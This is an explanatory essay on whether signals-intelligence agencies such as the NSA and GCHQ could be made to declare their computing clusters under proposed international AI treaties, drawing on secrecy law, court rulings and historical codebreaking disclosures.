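# Signals-intelligence secrecy and the declaration of intelligence agency computing

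## What a compute declaration asks for and what intelligence agencies compute

States produce signals intelligence by intercepting communications and other electronic signals. The agencies that do this work, including the National Security Agency (NSA) in the United States and GCHQ in Britain, depend on large amounts of computing capacity, or compute, and keep most facts about it secret. Researchers who work on the risks of artificial intelligence have drafted international agreements that would require states to disclose such facts. Each state would submit a declaration to a treaty body, the international organisation that receives and checks declarations. The declaration would list the state's clusters, which are sets of chips connected so that they can work on one task.

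Suppose the United States and China have joined such an agreement, and American cloud companies have reported the address of every data center and the number of chips inside. The NSA has a hall with several thousand AI accelerators, which are chips designed to train and run AI models, and it refuses to report anything. The agency argues that a rival who knew the location, number and type of its chips could work out how much traffic it can process and which codes it can break. China's negotiators reply that they would expect a forbidden training run to take place in an unlisted hall.

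The case is invented, but *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) anticipates it. Its commentary says that intelligence agencies and militaries "may not want any monitoring of their data centers", and that these data centers may exceed the proposed treaty's size limit while doing work unrelated to AI.

No treaty of this kind is in force, and Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for theirs does not exist. The steps governments took in 2026 were far more limited, and none obliges a state to list any chips. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reports that, after a summit in Washington in September, the two countries announced a channel for handling AI-related incidents and a dialogue on AI in November. In November, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed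 that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions, but neither side explained how that would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). The United Nations held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva over the summer, one of several meetings reviewed in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Wyckoff, 2026).

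### The contents of a declaration

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that wants to halt the development of AI that far exceeds human ability. Their draft is a useful example because it is a full treaty text with specific numbers. The duty to declare begins at 16 H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the performance of one Nvidia H100 accelerator, 989 trillion operations per second in a 16-bit number format. Chips count together if they are in the same place, are in servers connected by links faster than 25 gigabits per second, or work jointly on a task. Three servers with eight H100s each, in one building, would therefore have to be declared. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

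The number is based on training time. An H100 works about twice as fast in an 8-bit format, and the drafters assume that it achieves half of its theoretical speed. Sixteen of them then perform roughly 1.6 × 10<sup>16</sup> operations per second. At that rate they need 7.3 days to reach 10<sup>22</sup> operations, where the draft starts requiring approval for a training run, and two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup>, where it bans the run. An undeclared cluster just under the limit would take about as long.

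This limit is low enough to cover an intelligence agency's modest machine rooms as well as its large halls. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets a much higher bar. It covers only the use of thousands of AI chips over several months, which would exclude most small government clusters. An agency also could not count on the limit staying the same. Scher and colleagues already consider cutting it to 8 H100-equivalents. They also estimate that better algorithms reduce the operations needed for a given level of AI ability threefold each year, so the limit would have to keep falling unless research stopped.

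A declaration could cover seven matters, and the draft by Scher and colleagues deals with them in different places:

| Matter | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| Location | In the register of clusters, due within 120 days of the agreement taking effect |
| Owner | Not in the register |
| Chip type and number | In the register, with serial numbers where available |
| Power | Not in the register, but monitors on site may measure it |
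| Network | In the register, as the connections between the chips |
| Use | Not in the register, but the operator may have to declare workloads |
| Changes over time | A new register at least every 90 days, and 14 days' notice before chips move |

Omitting the owner would give an agency little cover, since the address of a guarded government compound usually identifies the tenant. Four registers a year with notice of each delivery, as in the last line of the table, would also reveal changes that a single register could not. A reader could see an agency expand one site and shrink another, and compare the dates with other events.

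Chip location is the most common item in proposals for AI agreements. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals and found that seven included a registry of chip locations and five included some reporting of what the chips do. The comparison covers only technical feasibility and expressly sets aside sovereignty, so it does not address whether an intelligence service would comply.

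Scher and colleagues also sketch a less demanding stage before the full treaty, in which the United States and China would exchange confidential disclosures once a year about their most consequential AI systems, including the hardware and the location and capacity of the data centers. An NSA data hall that ran no such system would presumably be left out of that exchange, though the sketch is too short to settle the point.

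### Who would read it

An intelligence agency has as much reason to care about who reads the list as about what it contains. The narrowest arrangement gives the list to the treaty body alone. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a closely related text with the same register and the same limit of 16, comes close to this. The register goes to a new international agency, which must protect any state secrets it receives and may share information about declared training runs only if it finds a violation. The remaining risk is a leak or a spy on the staff. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, faces the same risk, and Scher and colleagues point out that its employees have confidentiality duties backed by criminal penalties.

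Scher and colleagues chose differently in their own draft. Their technical body must also protect state secrets, but it has to pass everything it receives, including the registers, unfiltered to the United States and China. Both governments would use the material in verification efforts that build on their existing intelligence services. The NSA's entry would therefore reach the Chinese analysts best able to exploit it, and Britain, if it joined, would be disclosing GCHQ's clusters to both Washington and Beijing. The draft requires this sharing because its drafters do not expect either power to rely on an international body's word about the other. Sharing everything makes this version of the treaty the most likely to satisfy a suspicious rival, but it also gives an intelligence agency the most cause to resist it.

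Publishing the register would be a further step, which the draft does not provide for. Arms control offers a precedent for sharing sensitive data without publishing it. START I, the 1991 treaty on American and Soviet nuclear arms, came with a classified agreement under which the two sides exchanged coordinates and site diagrams, so each showed the data to its main adversary while keeping it from everyone else.

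Some researchers hope to further reduce the number of people who read declarations. Baker and colleagues use "declared" to mean self-reported, preferably through technology that protects confidentiality, so that a verifier can confirm a claim without seeing the sensitive material behind it. Many of the tools they describe do not exist yet or have not been tested against a determined state.

### Storage, codebreaking and AI

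Intelligence agencies do not publish inventories of their computers. Their work is still a fair guide to the hardware, because storing intercepts, breaking codes and running AI models strain different parts of a computer.

An agency that taps a cable or a satellite link receives a continuous stream of data. Its systems copy part of the stream to disk, extract details such as the sender, recipient and time, and build an index so that an analyst can later look up a phone number or a phrase. This work runs on servers with ordinary processors. Disk capacity and read speed limit it, and raw arithmetic matters little. A limit set in H100-equivalents is therefore a poor measure of such a site. Scher and colleagues add a second limit, on memory, but it covers only memory attached to accelerators, so disks don't count toward it.

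The ordinary processors do contribute some computing power. If a server processor without AI circuits performs roughly 5 trillion operations per second, about 3,200 of them equal 16 H100s. A big storage site could well have that many, and fewer would be needed if they were newer processors with built-in AI circuits.

Cryptanalysis, or codebreaking, means recovering the content of encrypted messages without being given the key. Some attacks try keys one after another. Others try to solve the mathematical problem the cipher relies on, such as finding the prime factors of a very large number. Trying keys means repeating one short routine an enormous number of times, which favours chips built to do only that. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group, built a machine from some 1,800 custom chips that found a key for DES, then the US government's standard cipher,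 in under three days. Chips like these shuffle bits and could not train a neural network, so they count for roughly zero H100-equivalents. Factoring relies more on general-purpose supercomputers. However, graphics processors, from which today's AI accelerators developed, are also good at some kinds of key search.

Agencies also have uses for AI models, such as transcribing and translating speech or picking out the few recordings that a linguist should hear. For this they need the same accelerators that commercial companies buy, and one modern rack is enough to exceed the limit. Scher and colleagues give Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 chips, as an example of a cluster that a state must declare.

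Whether the storage and codebreaking machines would appear in a declaration depends on how a treaty defines the chips it covers. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect that monitors would identify certain chips as AI chips and exclude the rest, as US export controls already do. Koopmanschap and Barten likewise analyze only accelerators, leaving out ordinary processors and consumer graphics cards. Under such a rule, the NSA would have to declare its AI hall but not its disks or custom codebreaking machines, which include much of what it most wants to hide.

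The 2025 draft goes further by extending "AI chips" to hardware that could effectively be repurposed for AI, though its commentary acknowledges that there is no clear line between such chips and others. Chips count if they could run or train AI models and together exceed the limit, and the list of examples includes "every supercomputer". An agency would therefore have to declare a supercomputer it used only for factoring, but still not custom key-search chips or disks. The text does not make clear whether several thousand ordinary processors in a storage site would count, and an agency's lawyers would surely want that settled before anyone signed.

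Even a narrow definition can bring inspectors close to an agency's other machines. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) considers how a state might hide accelerators at a declared data center, in places such as known server rooms, areas that supposedly contain no chips, and secret rooms. One remedy is for the state to declare what each room is for and for inspectors to check the layout. An agency with accelerators in one hall and intercept storage in the next would then have to declare what the storage hall is for and let inspectors look inside. It could avoid this by putting the accelerators in a separate building. The draft by Scher and colleagues would have states aim for such separation to make monitoring easier, though the commentary acknowledges that mixed sites are common and that splitting them may not be worth the inconvenience.

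### From existence to capability

The facts a declaration might ask for differ in how much they reveal. The existence of a site reveals the least. Its location and its size, whether in floor space, electrical power or number of chips, reveal more. Details of its processors, disks or special machines, and how they connect, are more revealing still. The most sensitive facts are how much traffic the agency can keep and search, which ciphers it can break, and how long breaking them takes. A state can disclose the less sensitive facts and keep the more sensitive ones secret, as the United States does with the NSA's data center in Utah, whose existence and location are public.

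A rival needs further information to get from one fact to the next. For example, a facility's power draw alone is weak evidence of what it contains. An H100 draws 700 watts, and Koopmanschap and Barten equate a 10-megawatt facility with about 10,000 H100-equivalents. That conversion works if the building contains accelerators and little else. If it holds disks, ordinary servers and codebreaking machines in unknown proportions, the same 10 megawatts could correspond to almost any amount of AI compute below that figure.

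The register in the 2025 draft removes that uncertainty for every cluster it covers, because it states the type, number and connections of the chips. It does not show what an agency can do with them. A Chinese analyst who learned from the register that the NSA had 5,000 accelerators at a given address would not know whether they transcribed telephone calls or tested keys. If they tested keys, the analyst would still have to guess the mathematical method, and a better method can help more than a great many extra chips. The declaration of workloads, which is part of the monitoring rules, would reveal much more about capability than the register does, so an agency would do well to object to that declaration first.

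A state might also try to declare how many chips it has but not where they are. Scher and colleagues reject this for present-day hardware because inspectors cannot confirm how chips are being used without first knowing their location. Scher and Thiergart describe a possible workaround in which a chip reports its own position by timing signals to a set of servers around the world, and might disclose only its general location. The weak point is the secret key the chip uses to sign its answers. Anyone who extracted that key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else, and a state that owns the chip could take as long as it needed to extract it.

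## The agencies' stated reasons and the law behind them

Intelligence agencies say that secrecy about their computers protects sources and methods, the legal and professional term for how they obtain intelligence. James Clapper, then the US Director of National Intelligence, made this argument about budgets in 2013, after Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked those of 16 American agencies to the Washington Post. According to TheBlaze's *Revealed*, which quotes the Post, Clapper said the budgets were secret because they could help foreign services discern America's "top national priorities, capabilities and sources and methods".

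The same concern applies to computing capacity, and it is serious for signals intelligence. A government that learns its messages are readable can change its cipher or stop using a channel, often quickly and cheaply, and the agency may lose access that took years to gain. Agencies also have reason to hide their limits, because a government that learns its rival lacks the machines to attack its cipher can keep using that cipher with confidence.

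### What American law protects

Congress provided the broadest protection in section 6 of the *National Security Agency Act of 1959*. Under it, no law may be read as requiring disclosure of the NSA's organization or functions, of information about its activities, or of the names, titles, salaries or number of its staff. The list does not include buildings, machines or electricity. The phrase "information about its activities" is broad enough that the NSA's lawyers could plausibly argue it covers the size of a computer hall, though it would be harder to argue that it covers a street address.

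Section 6 removes a duty to disclose but does not prohibit disclosure. The NSA could list its clusters voluntarily, and Congress could require a list in the statute implementing a treaty. The CIA has a similar exemption in 50 U.S.C. § 3507, which also covers organization, functions and staff but not premises.

Section 798 of the federal criminal code does prohibit disclosure, but only of classified information. In the U.S. Code (2011), it covers codes and ciphers, communications intelligence activities, and material obtained from intercepted messages. It also covers the design, construction, use, maintenance and repair of any device for cryptographic or communications intelligence purposes. The racks inside a building are devices in the ordinary sense, though the building itself is not. A register listing the type, number and connections of the chips in a codebreaking cluster would describe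 how the NSA had built such a device, so an employee who leaked a classified copy would probably be committing a crime.

An official who sent the same register to a treaty body might not be committing an offence, because the offence depends largely on giving the information to an "unauthorized person". The U.S. Code defines this as a person or agency without authorization from the president or the head of a designated department. A president who had signed the treaty could authorize the treaty body.

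Whether a fact about a site is classified in the first place depends on Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009. The order still defined the rules in August 2026, according to ISOO's *Reforming the "Court of Last Resort" for Declassification Decisions* (2026), a notice from the government office that oversees classification. The order, published in full in the Obama White House's *21st Century Government*, sets four conditions. The official must have the authority to classify. The information must belong to the government, be produced by or for it, or be under its control. It must fall into one of the eight categories in section 1.4. The official must also be able to identify or describe the damage that unauthorized disclosure could cause. If there is significant doubt about the need for secrecy, the official may not classify the information.

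Among the eight categories, (c) covers intelligence activities, sources, methods and cryptology. Category (g), which covers the vulnerabilities or capabilities of installations and infrastructure that relate to national security, comes closest to describing a data center. A data center's address is not a capability, but its floor space or power draw might indicate one, so an official could classify those figures after describing the damage that disclosure could cause.

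None of these laws specifically mentions the size or location of a building. The executive order can cover both, but only where an official judges that disclosure would do harm. Officials do not always reach that judgment, and the government acknowledges the NSA's data center in Utah. The condition about ownership and control also limits the order, so the government normally cannot classify a picture that a commercial satellite company takes of a site for its own customers.

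Because the rules are an executive order, they leave the president wide discretion. In mid-2026, Trump said that one of his officials could declassify "whatever" he wanted. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Trump says Pulte can declassify 'whatever' he wants* that a former official warned broad declassification could expose cyber exploits, endanger foreign relationships and get people killed. A president who wanted a compute treaty could use the same discretion to release the NSA's chip counts, even if the agency objected.

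### Neither confirming nor denying

British agencies rely on a practice called "neither confirm nor deny", or NCND. Britain's Freedom of Information Act gives people a right to know whether a public authority holds the information they ask for. The Ministry of Defence's *Guidance Note D7* (2009) explains that authorities may refuse to say whether they hold it, most often when a request concerns the intelligence agencies. The practice depends on consistency. If GCHQ denied false rumours and declined to comment on true ones, every "no comment" would confirm a rumour. GCHQ therefore has to refuse to comment even when the honest answer would be harmless.

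British ministers defend applying the policy of "neither confirm nor deny" (NCND) consistently. In December 2025 the government was still declining to name Stakeknife, an agent who had worked inside the Irish Republican Army. It argued in a ministerial statement, published by Parallel Parliament (2025), that officially identifying any agent, living or dead, "calls into question the whole premise of NCND" and could deter future informers.

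Eight days later, the UK Supreme Court backed the policy in its judgment *In the matter of an application by the Secretary of State*. A coroner investigating the murder of Liam Paul Thompson in Northern Ireland had planned to release "gists", or short summaries, of secret intelligence, and two lower courts had agreed. The Supreme Court found six errors in the coroner's decision and held that the public interest "clearly lies against disclosure", according to Belfast Media's *Topper Thompson murder Supreme Court rules against releasing key intelligence*.

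Lawyers have long complained that officials apply NCND too widely. *Legacy Issues* (Deb, Murray and Tan, 2025) describes its blanket use in response to questions about state agents in the Northern Ireland conflict. JUSTICE (2018), a British legal charity, found that authorities often invoked NCND without properly assessing the risk of disclosure, sometimes in reply to questions about completely implausible government activities. Officials give some of these refusals to stay consistent, so a refusal is not evidence that anyone has weighed the harm of disclosure.

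Recent British disputes over the policy of "neither confirm nor deny" (NCND) are about informers, who can be killed if they are exposed, so secrecy about a data center needs a different justification. Britain already acknowledges GCHQ's headquarters in Cheltenham. NCND would also be hard to apply in a treaty. A press officer can decline to answer a question, but a state that leaves a site off its register has in effect declared that the site contains no cluster above the limit. To keep NCND without making a false declaration, Britain would have to negotiate the right to give no answer about a certain class of sites, and its partners would then assume that such sites exist.

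### The mosaic argument

Officials who want to withhold a seemingly harmless fact usually rely on the mosaic argument, the claim that a rival can combine such facts to uncover a secret. The rival has fragments from satellites, purchase records or spies that fit several explanations, and the new fact rules some of those explanations out. The ones left may point to a capability or a target, and the rival then changes its behaviour. Since the agency rarely knows which fragments the rival has, it cannot be sure which release would do damage, so it prefers to release nothing.

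A compute register could help foreign analysts estimate the equipment it omits. Suppose Chinese analysts have estimated from cooling equipment that an NSA site draws 10 megawatts, but do not know what is inside. The register then shows 5,000 H100-equivalents at that address. At the rough rate of one megawatt per thousand, which Koopmanschap and Barten use, these accelerators draw about 5 megawatts. The analysts can then infer that the undeclared disks, ordinary servers and codebreaking machines draw about 5 megawatts in total, though they still do not know the mix. The NSA made a comparable argument about figures for water use at its Utah data center.

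The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit accepted the mosaic argument in *Halkin v. Helms* (1978), a lawsuit against the NSA. The plaintiffs were 27 people and organizations that had opposed the Vietnam War and believed the NSA had intercepted their international messages without warrants. They wanted the agency to admit or deny it. The Secretary of Defense refused, invoking the state secrets privilege, which lets the government keep evidence out of a lawsuit if its release would endanger national security.

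The plaintiffs argued that a bare yes or no would not show which circuits the NSA monitored. The court called this "naive" because a foreign government that had corresponded with several plaintiffs could compare the answers. If the NSA had the messages sent by one route and none of those sent by another, the foreign government would know which route to avoid. Knowing whose messages the NSA had would also show what American intelligence was interested in. The judges wrote that gathering foreign intelligence had come to resemble "the construction of a mosaic" from thousands of innocuous pieces.

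The court's reasoning is persuasive because it specifies who would make each inference and from what information. But the court was dealing with the targets of interception, and a list of targets leads to countermeasures much more directly than a count of chips does.

Section 1.7(e) of Executive Order 13526 contains a version of the same idea. It allows officials to classify a compilation of unclassified facts if together they reveal a connection that is worth classifying and that the separate facts do not reveal. A national register of clusters is a compilation, so the government might be able to classify it even if every NSA address in it were already public, because the list would show how the agency divides its computing among its sites.

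Judges have given several reasons for deferring to the government on such questions. In *Halkin*, the D.C. Circuit quoted an earlier ruling that courts are "ill-equipped" to review secrecy decisions about foreign intelligence, because the importance of one item may depend on knowing many others. The Supreme Court warned in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953) that too much judicial inquiry could force disclosure of the secret that the privilege protects. *Reynolds* requires the government to show only a reasonable danger of harm, according to the Congressional Research Service's summary in *Abu Zubaydah and the State Secrets Doctrine* (2022). The Supreme Court gave a constitutional reason in *United States v. Zubaydah* (2022), citing a "traditional reluctance to intrude" on the executive's authority in military and national security affairs.

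*Zubaydah* also concerned the location of a secret site. Abu Zubaydah, a prisoner at Guantánamo Bay, wanted two former CIA contractors to testify about his treatment at a CIA detention site. The European Court of Human Rights had concluded in 2015 that the site was in Poland, but the U.S. Supreme Court let the government refuse to confirm this. The Court reasoned that confirmation from CIA insiders would remove the possibility that unofficial reports were wrong, and could damage the agency's relationships with foreign services that had cooperated in secret.

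An intelligence agency could cite this ruling to keep a well-known address out of a declaration. The harm the court accepted was a breach of trust with a foreign partner, so the ruling would be more useful for a listening station that an ally hosts on condition that nobody admits it is there than for a cluster on American soil, which involves no such partner.

### Critics and the agencies' reply

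Germany's Federal Constitutional Court examined the mosaic argument in *Federal Government's refusal to disclose number of staff posted abroad* (2022). A member of parliament had asked how many people the domestic intelligence service had posted abroad in each year from 2015 to 2019. The government would not answer, even in classified form. It argued that the totals would let others draw conclusions about the service's capabilities, and that foreign services put such details together like a jigsaw puzzle.

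The judges agreed that foreign services can learn from combining details, but they ruled against the government because it had not explained how these particular totals could be useful in this way. They reasoned that if the government did not have to explain this, it could use the same argument to block the release of any information. They added that any effect of the totals on the service's capabilities would be minimal.

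A yearly total of staff is a fair analogy for a yearly total of chips, so the ruling gives some support to declaring national totals. It gives less support to the register in the draft by Scher and colleagues, which breaks the total down by place and type, because the German member had not asked for such a breakdown. A member of parliament also has a constitutional right to information, whereas a treaty body has only the rights that states agree to give it.

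In the United States, some of the sharpest criticism of *Halkin* came from Judge Bazelon of the same court, who wanted the full court to rehear the case. He objected that the panel had not weighed the plaintiffs' need for the information and had taken the government's secret statements at face value, and he accused it of a "willing suspension of disbelief". Part of the case concerned SHAMROCK, a programme in which the NSA obtained copies of international telegrams. A Senate committee had already described the programme at length, and in another lawsuit the government had admitted that the NSA acquired six of the plaintiff's messages.

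Other critics think the problem starts well before a case reaches court. In 1997 the Moynihan Commission, a bipartisan body that studied government secrecy, found a deep-rooted "culture of secrecy" in the executive branch. It urged Congress to let officials classify records only when there was a demonstrable need. Lauren Harper recounts this in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*, and notes that the government largely ignored the recommendation. Congress passed the Reducing Over-Classification Act in 2010, but Harper points out that executive orders still set nearly all the classification rules.

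Harper also cites figures for 2017, the last year with government-wide data. Officials made 58,501 original classification decisions and 49 million derivative ones, in which they carried an existing classification over into a new document, or more than 800 for each original decision. If an official once decided that the size of a computer hall was secret, later staff would mostly repeat the marking without reconsidering the damage disclosure could do. Appeals are also slow. ISOO reported in August 2026 that more than 1,200 were waiting before the panel with the final say on declassification, over half of them because agencies had missed their deadlines.

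Officials might also withhold information only because it is embarrassing. The executive order forbids them to classify information to conceal lawbreaking, inefficiency or error, or to avoid embarrassment, but an outsider has little chance of proving such a motive. According to the Congressional Research Service, Justice Gorsuch argued in his *Zubaydah* dissent that the government's only real reason for seeking dismissal was to impede the Polish investigation and avoid further embarrassment over past misdeeds. A compute declaration could embarrass an agency without helping any rival, for instance by revealing that an expensive data hall stood half empty.

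The agencies reply that outsiders cannot see the harm that secrecy prevents. When secrecy works, a target keeps using a channel that the agency can read, and outsiders don't hear about it. An agency that explained the danger in public would reveal part of what it was protecting. This reply has considerable merit. It means that the absence of known damage from disclosures proves little, and that a critic who finds a fact trivial may be missing the context that makes it important.

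But some of the critics had access to the secret evidence. Bazelon had read the classified statements in *Halkin*, and the trial judge, who had heard secret testimony from the NSA's deputy director, also saw no danger in admitting the SHAMROCK intercepts. Arlen Specter was chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee when he told the director of central intelligence in 1996 that nobody had "articulated or explained" the reasons for keeping the intelligence budget secret. The Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Agency Budgets Revealed in Washington Post* (2013), which quotes the exchange, acknowledges that such views were in the minority. Still, they show that people who see the secret evidence do not always find the agencies' case convincing. An agency that cannot explain its reasons in public should have to explain them to people with security clearances.

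### Four questions for a secrecy claim

The statutes, rulings and objections suggest four questions that an agency should be able to answer, in private if necessary, about each fact it wants to leave out of a declaration.

1. Does the fact tell a rival something new? A news report had put the NSA's budget at about $10 billion shortly before the Snowden leak showed that it was $10.8 billion, as the Federation of American Scientists noted, so that one figure added little. Official confirmation can count as new if the rival was unsure. An agency that relies on the mosaic argument should also be able to name the picture that the fact would help complete.

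2. Does it concern capability and not only size? An agency may argue that the number of accelerators in a hall, which is only a size, reveals which ciphers they can break, but it then has to show the calculation.

3. Could the rival act on it? The foreign governments in *Halkin* could have moved their messages to another circuit. It is less clear what China would do differently on learning that the NSA owns 5,000 accelerators, since a careful government already uses the strongest ciphers it can. An address might be more useful, because it tells a rival where to send spies or aim missiles.

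4. Would a narrower protection do? Under Executive Order 13526, officials mark which portions of a document are secret so that the rest need not be. The Federal Constitutional Court faulted the German government for refusing even a classified answer, and in *Zubaydah* Justice Kagan would have allowed questions about the prisoner's treatment that avoided the location. For a data center, the equivalent might be to report a region instead of an address, or to show the entry to a few cleared inspectors and keep it from the other governments. An agency that wants to report nothing at all should have to explain why none of these would be enough.

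## Past disclosures and what followed them

Governments have lost or given up intelligence secrets many times, and in some cases historians know how the rival responded. Some disclosures revealed to a foreign government which of its messages an agency could read. Others revealed only the existence of an agency or programme, or a country's total intelligence spending. A register of computing clusters would reveal more than a spending total but much less than a list of broken ciphers, so both kinds of case are relevant.

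### Revealing which messages an agency can read

On 12 May 1927, police in London raided the Soviet trade delegation and the trading company Arcos. They were looking for secret papers allegedly stolen from the War Office, according to the University of Warwick's *The ARCOS raid and the break in Anglo-Soviet relations, 1927*. They did not find the papers, and Stanley Baldwin's government, which was about to break off relations with Moscow, needed other evidence. It had Soviet telegrams that the Government Code and Cypher School (GC&CS), the forerunner of GCHQ, had intercepted and decoded.

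Baldwin told the House of Commons on 24 May that agents working for Moscow had been seeking military documents (Hansard, 1927). The government also published a White Paper quoting the telegrams. In the debate of 26 May, a member read out the last of them, which the Soviet chargé d'affaires had sent from London on 18 May (Hansard, 1927). Moscow could therefore see that Britain was reading its current cipher, not just an old one. The chargé denied that his embassy had sent or received such telegrams, according to a press report in Papers Past, an archive of New Zealand newspapers.

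Until 1927, Soviet clerks turned each message into numbers and disguised them by adding further numbers from a table. They reused the tables, so codebreakers with enough messages could work the tables out. *British SIGINT and the Bear, 1919-1941* (McKay, 1997) describes how GC&CS did this with a large supply of telegrams from the Peking post office. After the disclosure, Moscow adopted the one-time pad, in which the added numbers are random and clerks use each page only once. A correctly used pad leaves no pattern, so no amount of computing will break it. Britain lost the ability to read Soviet diplomatic traffic in 1927.

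This is one of the better-documented cases, because McKay worked from the internal histories of GC&CS and the loss followed soon after the disclosure. Boksa quotes Alastair Denniston, the head of GC&CS, as writing that the government had found it "necessary to compromise our work beyond question". Bletchley Park says Denniston was also appalled by an earlier disclosure in 1923, when a British protest note revealed the codebreaking. That disclosure did less damage, because GC&CS broke the Soviet Union's new cipher after several months.

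The damage in 1927 was also confined to the government whose telegrams Baldwin had used. Around 1930, GC&CS was still decoding about 300 diplomatic messages a month, including American, Japanese, Italian and French ones. It could even read some Soviet traffic. From 1930 John Tiltman, one of its best cryptanalysts, broke messages of the Comintern, Moscow's organisation of foreign communist parties.

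Germany made a similar change in the same year, and in this case the evidence comes from Germany itself. NSA's *The Room 40 Compromise* (1960), which the agency declassified in 2012, traces the change to an American lawsuit. Amos Peaslee, a New York lawyer, wanted to prove that Germany had sabotaged American factories and depots during the First World War. In August 1925 he visited Admiral Reginald Hall, the wartime head of British naval intelligence. Hall let him read more than 10,000 German messages decoded by Room 40, the Royal Navy's codebreaking office, and Peaslee copied 264 of them. He gave the copies to the German government in March 1927.

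The dates and addresses on the messages showed which German links Britain had been reading, and the text showed that Britain had reconstructed the codebooks. Within weeks, according to captured German documents, the army and the Foreign Office began urgent work on better ciphers. The Foreign Office made far more use of one-time pads, and the army added a plugboard to the Enigma cipher machine, which greatly increased the number of possible settings. In the late 1930s GC&CS recovered the wiring of an Enigma without a plugboard, as McKay reports, but it could not read the army's version until Polish mathematicians shared their methods in 1939.

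The NSA study gives the cause with less certainty than the timing. Former insiders were also publishing stories about Room 40 in the 1920s, and the German navy had adopted a version of Enigma before Peaslee handed over his copies. The NSA also had an obvious interest in showing that disclosure does harm. But the study supports the agencies' claim that outsiders often cannot see the harm. Nothing in German traffic revealed the new effort at the time, and Britain and the United States discovered its results years later, when they could not read important German networks.

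Historians disagree more about Herbert Yardley's *The American Black Chamber* (1931). Yardley had run the American codebreaking office until Secretary of State Henry Stimson closed it in 1929. His book described the office's work, including how his staff had read Japan's instructions to its negotiators at the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22. William Friedman, who led the US Army's new codebreaking team, thought the book would lead other countries to adopt stronger ciphers.

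Japan introduced a cipher machine for its diplomats in the early 1930s, but it had started developing the machine before Yardley's book came out. Friedman's team broke the machine by about 1936. David Kahn, Yardley's biographer, doubted that the book did lasting harm. The book may have sped up a change that Japan was already making, but the sequence of events alone is not enough to determine whether it did.

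On 7 June 1942, at the end of the Battle of Midway, the *Chicago Tribune* reported that the US Navy had known Japan's plans in advance, and it named many of the Japanese ships. Its reporter, Stanley Johnston, had seen a list of them aboard a troopship. The article did not mention codebreaking, but the Navy worried that Japan would realise the list must have come from it. Nobody has found good evidence that Japan did. The Justice Department took the matter to a grand jury, but Navy officials refused to explain the harm to the jurors because doing so would have confirmed that they had broken the code. The jury declined to charge anyone.

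Japan changed its naval code that summer, and some American officers blamed the *Tribune*. But navies changed codes regularly, and historians have found no sign in Japanese records that anyone in Tokyo acted on the article.

In 1948 the Soviet Union replaced or tightened one military and government communications system after another, and by the end of October American and British codebreakers could read very little of the traffic. NSA historians have called this perhaps the most serious intelligence loss in American history. They link it to William Weisband, a Russian linguist who worked for the US Army's codebreakers and spied for Moscow. Prosecutors never charged Weisband with espionage, but a judge jailed him for a year for ignoring a grand jury summons.

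The main Soviet evidence comes from Alexander Vassiliev, a former KGB officer who copied extracts from KGB files in the 1990s. According to one extract, reports from an agent, whom historians identify as Weisband, led to new defences and made American codebreaking much less effective. Some historians still think the Soviet Union was overhauling its communications anyway and that Weisband only sped this up. The Americans could still work on wartime Soviet messages they had already recorded, which Moscow had encrypted with partly reused one-time pads. They continued this work until 1980 and eventually translated about 3,000 messages.

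In the cases with the clearest damage, the rival learned that someone was reading a particular set of messages and then protected them. The damage had little to do with the size of the codebreaking organisation. GC&CS employed 94 people in 1924, according to McKay. Moscow could not have learned from that number alone that its own cipher had been broken.

### A machine that gave away its target

Colossus is a harder case, because it was computing equipment, and its design would have revealed what it did. Tommy Flowers and other Post Office engineers built the first one around the start of 1944 for Bletchley Park, the wartime home of GC&CS. Ten were running by the end of the war. They helped break the Lorenz cipher, which the German high command used for teleprinter messages.

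Colossus read intercepted messages from punched tape and compared them with patterns it generated electronically. The patterns repeated after 41, 31, 29, 26 and 23 steps, the same lengths as five of the wheels in the Lorenz machine. Any foreign cipher expert who saw those numbers would have known which machine Britain had attacked. The expert would also have learned the method, which might work on similarly built ciphers.

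Officials feared that countries still using comparable ciphers would abandon them, so Britain dismantled most of its Colossus machines and hid the rest. It released the first photographs in 1975 and a full technical report only in 2000. Nobody has publicly identified any intelligence that Britain lost after 1975, but such ciphers were obsolete by then, so this does not show what disclosure in 1946 would have done. Because of the secrecy, histories of computing for decades credited American machines with advances that Tommy Flowers had made first.

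Describing a custom codebreaking machine in this much detail in a declaration would raise the same problem, but a count of commercial accelerators would not, because Nvidia sells the same chip to film studios and intelligence agencies. Even for Colossus, declaring that Bletchley had ten electronic machines of a certain power would have revealed far less than a circuit diagram.

### Admitting that satellites and their agency exist

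President Jimmy Carter acknowledged in October 1978 that the United States used photographic satellites to check arms control agreements. Officials had worried that admitting this would provoke countries that disliked being photographed and lead to demands for the pictures. The Soviet Union already knew about the satellites. In 1972 it had signed agreements that forbade each side to interfere with the other's "national technical means" of verification, which both governments understood to include photographic satellites. No government has publicly shown that Carter's statement did any damage.

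Another satellite disclosure that year harmed American intelligence. William Kampiles, a former CIA employee, sold the Soviet Union a manual for the KH-11, a new satellite that sent its pictures to the ground by radio instead of dropping film in capsules as older satellites did. American officials concluded that Soviet forces had not recognised the KH-11 as a camera and so had not always covered sensitive equipment when it passed overhead. Unlike Carter's general admission, the manual showed them what the satellite could see and so gave them a reason to change their behaviour.

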